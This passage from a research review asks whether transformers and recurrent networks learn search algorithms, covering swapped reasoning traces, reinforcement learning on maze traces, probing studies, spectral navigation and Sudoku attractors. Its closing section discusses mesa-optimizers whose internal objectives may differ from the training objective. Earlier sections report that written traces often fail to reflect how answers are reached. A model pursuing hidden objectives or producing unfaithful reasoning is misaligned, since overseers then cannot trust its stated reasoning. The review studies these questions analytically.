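None of the models trained on swapped traces wrote a valid trace, but for models trained from scratch, swapped traces worked at least as well as correct ones. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the comparison with different starting weights on mazes with loops, and the models trained on swapped traces again did better, 86.8% to 64.9%.

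It is unclear why irrelevant traces help. They might give the model more positions at which to compute before it answers, as pause tokens can. Training on meaningless filler of the same length would test this. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning. As evidence, they found that accuracy fell when they swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set, and recovered when they swapped all of them.

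Swapped traces worked less well for Qwen3 8B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. Its accuracy was lower with swapped traces than with no traces on four of the five test sets. Correct traces greatly improved its accuracy on the mazes with long corridors, where every correct answer had a valid trace. The researchers see these results as a sign that their findings extend to pretrained models, but the results support only the weaker claim that a model can answer correctly after an invalid trace.

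Puduppully and colleagues found a clearer limit in arithmetic. A model trained on swapped traces answered 81.7% of problems correctly within the training range, but most of its correct answers were on short problems. Its accuracy was 19.9% at 15 operations and 17.4% at 23, barely better than the 15% a model would get by always answering zero. The model trained on correct traces scored 98.8% and 58.0% at those two lengths. Irrelevant traces seem to do serious harm only when a model can't work out the answer without writing its steps down.

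An invalid trace can also be helpful. The arithmetic model trained on traces with 10% shuffling reached 60.1% on problems with 23 operations, slightly above the model trained on intact traces, although none of the traces it generated passed the checks. The shuffled traces probably still contained most of the useful content.

### Rewarding only the answer

Many language models go through reinforcement learning after their initial training, usually with a reward for correct answers. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models this way to test whether it would make the traces more accurate. For each maze, the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training reinforced the more successful ones.

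Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model trained on mazes with loops from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% and validity hardly changed (97.1% to 98.2%). The models trained on swapped traces reached 98.5% and 99.5% accuracy and still never wrote a valid trace. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make traces worse, but rewarding the answer doesn't directly encourage valid traces.

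The type of error also changed. For the model trained on mazes with loops, the first error was closing a cell that was not on the frontier in 40.2% of all outputs, up from 18.0%. A model that had learned to skip some of the "create" entries would make this error while still writing a useful outline of a search. The checker would reject that outline just as it rejects nonsense, because one missing entry makes a trace invalid.

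### Why depth-first traces are harder to learn

Whether a model can imitate an algorithm depends partly on what the trace records. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to write the order in which BFS or DFS visits the nodes of a 20-node tree. The models learned BFS reliably but stayed at low accuracy much longer on DFS.

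The BFS trace includes the queue of nodes still to visit, so the model can read the next node from the most recent part of the trace. When DFS returns to a node, it has to check whether it has visited all of that node's children. The basic DFS trace contains this information but records each visit in a different place.

Phua and colleagues measured the effect on trees with one root and k leaves. If a model retrieves each visit correctly with probability r, and errors are independent, it retrieves all k visits correctly with probability rᵏ. With r = 0.99, this is 96% for four leaves, 53% for 64 and 28% for 128. Measured accuracy declined roughly in line with this formula, except at 128 leaves.

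When the researchers listed the visited children in the trace at every return, DFS became as easy to learn as BFS. For 64 children, the list lengthened the trace from 455 to 7,402 tokens. With enough training, the model could also handle 64 children without the list, but with 128 its accuracy stayed at 1.6% even with extra memory tokens.

The comparison is only weak evidence that transformers are better suited to BFS than to DFS, because the basic DFS trace, unlike the BFS trace, leaves out the state that the algorithm needs. It is compatible with Ma and Sojoudi's proof that a transformer can learn DFS from written moves, and it may help explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks had trouble with long backtracks.

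### Inside models trained on traces

Two studies looked at the internal computation of models that write out searches. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on Countdown traces. The traces came from a modified version of A* and included an explicit marker for backtracking. Probes could detect whether the target was still reachable from the current numbers and whether the final answer would be correct. Near the end of a trace, the probe for final-answer correctness scored about 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

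The researchers then tried to improve the model's answers by shifting its hidden state in the direction associated with success. In one of the best results, this corrected five of 256 answers but made three correct ones wrong. No method consistently improved the answers. The model may still use the information in a form that adding a fixed vector doesn't reproduce.

Even a successful intervention would not have shown that the model runs A*, because A* estimates the distance to the target but has no variable that records whether the target is reachable. Probing for the contents of the frontier, or for the state with the lowest total cost, would compare the model with A* more directly.

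In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) built a transformer that can use its middle layers in any order, with a small component called a router choosing which layer to run next. They trained it to write traces of BFS, DFS, A*, bidirectional search and dead-end filling on loop-free 8 × 8 mazes. The traces for all five algorithms were lists of cells in the same format, differing only in the order of the cells.

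For each algorithm, the researchers found the order of layers that the router typically chose. They then removed the algorithm's name from the prompt and forced the model to use that order. The model still wrote that algorithm's trace with nearly 100% accuracy, so the order of the layers determines which search it writes.

This result is partly due to the design. Only the router could read the algorithm's name during training, so the name could affect the trace only through the router's choices. The experiment doesn't show what each layer computes. The layers might carry out steps of the algorithms, or their order might just act as a label that selects one of five learned ways to continue a list.

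### Form, validity and dependence

A claim that a model has learned to search by writing out its steps can mean that the written trace resembles the algorithm's, that the trace is a valid run of the algorithm, or that the model's answer depends on the trace.

| Question | Studies that address it | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output look like the algorithm's? | Lehnert and colleagues; Gandhi and colleagues; Rahmani and colleagues | Often, and sometimes it is an exact copy |
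| Is it a valid run? | Valmeekam and colleagues; Puduppully and colleagues | Usually on familiar problems, much less often on harder ones |
| Does the answer depend on it? | Phua and colleagues directly, for single decisions; the swapped-trace experiments indirectly | It depends on the model and the task |

An exact copy of a search trace is also a valid run of the algorithm, but neither exactness nor validity shows whether the model uses the trace to reach its answer. The swapped-trace experiments show that a model can learn to answer without a relevant trace, but a model trained on correct traces might still use the ones it writes.

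Valmeekam and colleagues' error counts give a little evidence about whether the model's answer depends on its trace. Among traces with no other error, about 16% from the model trained on loop-free mazes and 14% from the model trained on mazes with loops implied a different path from the one the model then gave, so the answer did not follow from the trace. Even when the two agreed, the model could have worked out both from the maze. An experimenter could test this by taking a maze with two equally short routes and replacing the model's trace with a valid one that finds the other route. If the answer depends on the trace, it should switch to that route.

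Phua and colleagues ran a related test on single decisions in 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false to satisfy every clause in a list. They trained a transformer on the written runs of a backtracking solver and collected pairs of runs that reached the same state through different earlier steps. The right decision to continue or back up depends only on the current state, but the transformer chose the same next action in only 71.4% of 28,420 pairs.

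When the researchers deleted the earlier steps but kept a full description of the current state, the share of puzzles that this transformer solved fell from 16.5% to 4.8%. Another transformer, trained on the same runs but able to attend only to the current state, solved 93.4%. The first transformer depended on parts of its written record that a backtracking search would ignore.

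## Networks that search but match no textbook algorithm

Several of the networks described so far only partly resemble a known algorithm. Researchers can still work out what such a network does, and sometimes they write a new algorithm to describe it.

### Shortest paths from a graph's spectrum

Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer transformers to write the shortest path between two nodes in undirected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. They found no evidence of a traditional shortest-path algorithm and proposed a new one, Spectral Line Navigation (SLN), which estimates how far apart edges are and moves towards the goal.

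SLN begins by giving every edge a position. Two edges count as neighbours if they share a node, and dᵢ is the number of neighbours of edge i. SLN builds a table called the normalised Laplacian, with an entry for every pair of edges:

L(i,j) = 1 if i and j are the same edge, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) if they are neighbours, and 0 otherwise

An eigenvector of this table is a list x, with one number for each edge, that satisfies Lx = λx for some number λ, called its eigenvalue. The set of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. When λ is small, neighbouring edges tend to have similar numbers, so the eigenvector works as a rough map. SLN uses the k eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues to give each edge k coordinates.

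To choose a step, SLN compares every edge at the current node with every edge at the goal, and follows the one closest to a goal edge. In the original nine-cell maze, a single eigenvector is enough to get from A to I. Its eigenvalue is about 0.21, and it assigns these numbers:

| B–C | A–B | A–D | D–G | G–H | D–E | E–F | F–I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.457 | 0.507 | 0.185 | 0 | 0 | −0.185 | −0.507 | −0.457 |

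The only edge at the goal is F–I.

| Current cell | Distance of each edge from F–I | Next cell |
|---|---|---|
| A | A–B 0.96, A–D 0.64 | D |
| D | A–D 0.64, D–G 0.46, D–E 0.27 | E |
| E | D–E 0.27, E–F 0.05 | F |
| F | E–F 0.05, F–I 0 | I |

One eigenvector would not be enough if the goal were H. SLN would reach G, but D–G and G–H both have the number 0, so the numbers would not distinguish continuing to H from turning back to D. Adding the next eigenvector breaks the tie.

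### How well the evidence supports it

Cohen and colleagues derived SLN from two observations. First, some attention heads in the second layer attend mainly to edges that contain the current node, and others to edges that contain the goal. In the model with four heads, the first kind gave edges containing the current node an average normalised weight of 0.75, against 0.03 for other edges. Second, the distances between the edges' hidden states after the first layer closely followed the distances between their spectral positions, with a correlation of 0.92 in the four-head model.

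A hand-written version of SLN found a shortest path in 99.32% of test problems, and the transformer did so in 99.42%. The similar scores are weak evidence that the transformer runs SLN, because BFS would score 100%, which is almost as close to the transformer's score. Comparing the errors of SLN and the transformer would give stronger evidence. The transformer tends to fail when many paths are only slightly longer than the shortest one, and SLN should fail on the same graphs.

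The 99.32% figure also makes SLN look better than it is. One eigenvector was enough for about 80% of graphs, but the researchers increased the number for the others until SLN succeeded. They give no rule for choosing the number of eigenvectors without already knowing the answer.

Cohen and colleagues made one prediction from SLN, that a network would need more than 45 numbers per hidden state because the graphs have up to 45 edges. Networks with 64 learned the task, and those with 32 learned it only when the graphs had fewer edges. But any method that stores a distinct vector for each edge might need that many numbers. SLN itself needs fewer than the prediction assumes, since the transformer's hidden states matched best with only four eigenvectors.

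The network's small depth also doesn't rule out a method like repeated doubling, because the longest path in these graphs has nine steps, the most that Ye and colleagues' construction can cover in two layers. An intervention is still needed to test whether the network uses SLN. If it does, moving one edge's hidden state closer to those of the goal's edges should make the network follow that edge, even into a dead end.

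SLN may not count as a search. It keeps no frontier, follows one path and never returns to an earlier choice. An agent that follows the finished values of value iteration also just steps to the best neighbour, but only after value iteration has compared the routes. SLN's eigenvectors play a partly similar role, since each one depends on the whole graph. However, they summarise how the graph is connected without listing or comparing any routes, so "navigation" seems a better word for SLN than "search".

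### Hidden states that settle on an answer

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a transformer with 27 million parameters that repeatedly updates its hidden state, in up to 16 rounds. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduced it, shows the answer decoded after each round. On mazes, the model seemed to explore several paths at once and then eliminate the bad ones, as breadth-first search might. On Sudoku, it seemed to try digits and backtrack from dead ends, which the paper compares to depth-first search. The paper presents these as first impressions and leaves a definitive answer to later work.

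Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked the hidden state on difficult Sudoku puzzles. The average error over many puzzles fell smoothly from round to round, but on individual puzzles the error usually stayed level for many rounds and then dropped to zero almost at once. During those level rounds, the hidden state often stayed near an attractor, a state towards which nearby states move when the model updates them. Some attractors correspond to the correct solution and others to a wrong one. The model solved some puzzles immediately and others after a sudden jump away from a wrong attractor. On the rest, it either wandered without settling or settled on a wrong answer.

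On Sudoku, HRM produces a complete grid in every round, often with repeated digits, whereas a depth-first search (DFS) would fill in one cell at a time and back up at each contradiction. In a puzzle that Ren and Liu examined closely, the starting state determined the result. The model found the solution in one or two rounds when it started nearer the correct attractor, and was stuck for a long time or permanently when it started nearer the wrong one. Nothing in this behaviour suggests that HRM keeps a list of untried choices, as DFS does.

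HRM also failed on some puzzles with only one empty cell, which a DFS would solve in at most nine attempts. These failures disappeared when Ren and Liu added easier puzzles to the training data, so they are evidence against the use of DFS only in the original model.

Local search is a closer textbook match. It keeps one complete candidate and changes it to reduce the number of conflicts. Ren and Liu define the conflict count of a grid as

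E = Σ max(0, count(d,u) − 1), summed over every digit d and every row, column and box u

where count(d,u) is the number of times d appears in u. A row with three 5s and no other repeats adds 2. In their example, the wrong attractor lay in a shallow dip of E, so conflicts first rose slightly on the way to the correct solution and then fell to zero. Local search gets stuck in such dips. But Ren and Liu consider it premature to say that HRM minimises E, and one example would not establish it.

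Restarting from a different point is a standard way to improve local search, and it helped HRM too. Ren and Liu gave the model versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding the easier training puzzles and votes from several saved versions of the model raised it to 96.9%. Relabelling would be unnecessary for a DFS that runs to completion, but it might help one cut off after a fixed number of steps. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) describes a related model that runs from many random starting states and favours the runs that settle best. It solved 99.8% of Sudoku puzzles of the same kind.

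### Trapped or unfinished

A model that gives a wrong answer after its last round may need more rounds rather than be trapped. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller relative of HRM, on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. The share of puzzles solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% in one version and from 74.4% to 91.9% in the other.

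In the first version, the hidden states for puzzles the model solved late were still changing rapidly at step 16, and those for puzzles it never solved kept changing until the end. This is hard to reconcile with *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, which reports that failed runs of the Tiny Recursive Model level off at stable wrong states. The error can stay steady while the hidden state keeps changing, which may explain part of the difference.

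Wrong attractors exist, at least in small models. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) reports 51 computer-assisted proofs for models trained on 4 × 4 Sudoku. Each proof shows that a particular wrong attractor disappears as the input gradually changes. The cases were selected, so they do not show how often wrong attractors cause failures.

The maze results also make BFS less likely, at least a version that advances one cell per round. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that HRM's maze solutions largely stabilise after the first update. The shortest routes in these mazes have more than 110 steps, so such a search would not reach the goal in 16 rounds. But each round passes through several layers, and a method that joins stretches of route could cover the distance.

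Rodrigues and Kang also found that HRM organises its hidden state differently for the two tasks. The model has a slowly updated part and a quickly updated part. In Sudoku, the developing solution is mainly in the slow part. In mazes, replacing the quick part with a copy from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth round onwards, while replacing the slow part had little effect until the end. Finding a search algorithm in the Sudoku model therefore wouldn't show that the maze model runs it too, even though the two models have the same design.

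### One block with several functions

A looped transformer reuses one block of layers, so each loop could correspond to one step of an algorithm. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, tested this on graphs in which every node has exactly one outgoing edge. The network had to name the node eight steps from the start. Because there is only one route to follow, the task doesn't require search.

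During training, the researchers scored only the network's final answer. When they decoded an answer after every loop, the same network advanced mainly one node per loop in some runs and mainly two in others. Once it reached the answer, it stayed there.

To find out what determines how many nodes the block advances per loop, Wu and colleagues kept its weights fixed and trained a small linear layer to adjust the hidden state before one extra loop. The layer processes each token separately, so it cannot follow an edge by itself. With one version of the layer, the block advanced one node in 99.6% of cases, and with another it advanced two nodes in 98.2%.

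They then swapped attention patterns, which determine where each token reads from, between one-step and two-step runs and left the content at those positions unchanged. Putting the two-step pattern into a one-step run raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. The incoming hidden state therefore selects the operation largely by changing where the block reads.

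The steps that the added layer could produce depended on how the network was trained. In networks trained on the correct node after every loop, the layer could produce a single step in 100% of cases but a double step in only 13.2%. In networks trained on the final answer alone, it could produce a single step in 66.5% of cases and a double step in 50.5%.

A block can change its function and still be running one algorithm, just as a DFS program moves forward or backs up depending on its state. But a researcher who assumes one step per loop could look for a frontier at the wrong time and wrongly conclude that the network has none.

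In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that once a hidden state stops changing, skipping a loop makes no difference and successive loops look identical, whatever the network did earlier. Measurements near the end of a run therefore can't show how the network reached its answer, so the researchers recorded when each part of the answer reached its final value. One of their tasks is equivalent to tracking the order of four cards through a series of shuffles and reporting it after each one.

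The networks worked along the series of shuffles at a constant speed, set by the number of loops in training. Those trained with one loop per shuffle solved one position per loop, and those trained with a quarter as many loops solved four positions per loop. They learned none of the three methods that seemed likely from theory: a shortcut with a fixed number of steps, a doubling method, and gradual refinement of the whole answer.

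### Responses to a failed match

One response is to add new reference algorithms. Textbook algorithms were mostly designed for people to write and conventional computers to run, so there is little reason to expect training to find only those. SLN and the constant-speed method of Zhang and colleagues are both simple enough to write down and run without the network, and an experiment could prove either wrong. But a network's own weights also specify a procedure, one that matches the network perfectly, so a new reference algorithm is useful only if it is much simpler than the network and predicts behaviour that was not used to devise it.

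A network's mechanism can also be described by its parts. An algorithm's name implies certain properties, such as BFS's guarantee of a shortest route, and a network may have only some of them. Knowing the Sokoban network's path channels and the rule that extends them was enough for researchers to predict a failure on large boards and partly repair it. They could not have worked out which weights to change from the label "bidirectional search". The table describes six networks by their parts.

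| Network | State kept | Expansion | Evaluation | Revision | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral transformer, if it runs SLN | Positions of edges, current node and goal | One edge at a time | Distance to the goal's edges | None | At the goal |
| Path-merging transformers | A set of connected nodes for each node | Joins two sets | None identified | None identified | After the last layer |
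| Looped block on graph walks | Progress along the path | Usually one or two nodes per loop | None needed | None needed | Stays at the answer |
| HRM on Sudoku | Hidden state that decodes to a full grid | No separate branches; updates the whole state | None confirmed; possibly conflicts | Any cell can change | Learned halting signal, or 16 rounds |
| Sokoban network | Strength of each direction at each square | Extends routes from boxes and targets | Competition between routes | Negative activation erases routes | Targets and walls end a route |
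| Leela without external search | Future moves on their squares | Not identified | No separate value found for each line | Late layers can reject a move | After the last layer |

Describing a method by its parts can also be too vague. Rodrigues and Kang call HRM's method "constraint-aware iterative refinement", which does not specify which cell changes next or what makes a change an improvement. That phrase would fit many models that solve Sudoku in several rounds.

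Researchers can also describe a network as a mixture of an algorithm and heuristics. Training rewards low error, whether or not the network uses a single consistent method. Brinkmann and colleagues needed both backward chaining and a rule about leaves to account for their network's answers in deep trees, and the maze networks retrained on loops may combine dead-end filling with local rules. But a mixture can explain any result after the fact unless researchers state in advance when each component applies.

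The last option is to avoid the word "search". It suggests that a network considers alternatives and would cope with unfamiliar problems, so using it loosely can mislead people about what the network will do. In Leela, researchers have found look-ahead but no full comparison of lines, and the term "look-ahead" avoids claiming one. Ren and Liu prefer "guessing" for HRM, while *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* describes similar behaviour in the Tiny Recursive Model as "adaptive search", a disagreement that is partly about terminology.

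The description by parts should come first, because writing a new reference algorithm, dividing a mixture and deciding whether "search" applies all require knowing what alternatives the network represents and how it selects among them.

### Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer

The choice of words matters most in AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. Its objective may differ from the training objective, because training selects for good results and does not set the internal objective directly.

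An optimizer is defined by its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so, although its designer did.

A network can be a mesa-optimizer without matching a textbook algorithm, because the definition does not say how the search must work. Matching one is also not enough to make a network a mesa-optimizer. For example, a network that fills dead ends in a maze matches a known algorithm exactly, but it deletes cells by a local rule and never scores one route against another.

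The definition also needs some interpretation when applied to SLN. At each node, SLN compares a few possible edges by an explicit score and takes the best, which could count as a search over outputs. But an image classifier also picks the label with the highest score, and Hubinger and colleagues say that such networks are not, in general, optimizers. Choosing the highest-scoring item from a short list therefore can't be enough to make a network an optimizer.

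Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their Sokoban network settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Earlier work had argued that transformers can carry out linear regression internally, but Taufeeque and colleagues do not count this as agentic behaviour. There is a good case that their network meets the first half of the definition of a mesa-optimizer, which requires search. The network builds routes for boxes, sometimes holds two routes for the same box, and keeps one of them. The search space is small, and the network assembles each box's route from pieces without scoring complete plans for the level, but the definition does not require a large or exhaustive search.

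The objective is harder to find. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret route strengths as a learned value function, but the network prefers short routes because they connect first, so this preference is not explicitly represented in any ordinary sense. They think the network's separate value output probably counts active squares in the path channels. If so, it evaluates a plan the network has already made, and nobody has shown that it helps choose the plan.

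The best candidate for an explicit objective is the network's record of where the targets are. An experimenter could test this by adding a false target to that record while leaving the board unchanged. If the network built routes around the walls to the false target in unfamiliar levels, its goal would be a separate part that the planning process uses. That part would still hold a goal location rather than a function that scores plans. On present evidence, the network searches in a limited sense, but it meets the full definition only if "explicitly represented" includes preferences built into the weights.

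There is a similar difficulty with HRM. The number of rule violations in a Sudoku grid would be a clear objective, and Rodrigues and Kang's probes could decode violations with about 88% accuracy. But removing the directions the probes used had no more effect than removing random ones, so there is no good evidence that the model uses those directions to choose its answer.

Another objection is that even if such a network is a mesa-optimizer, it could pursue only a very narrow range of goals. The Sokoban network's filters encode pushes on a grid, and nothing suggests that it could plan for anything else. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about objectives and search procedures that generalise to the real world, and this network's do not.

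This objection does not affect the definition, which does not require any minimum range of goals. A narrow goal can also differ from the intended one, as with the imagined maze network that heads for the top right corner instead of the exit. But the objection does limit what the Sokoban result implies for safety, because the result is weak evidence that more general systems will develop goals of their own. The network is still useful for studying how a trained system stores and revises plans.
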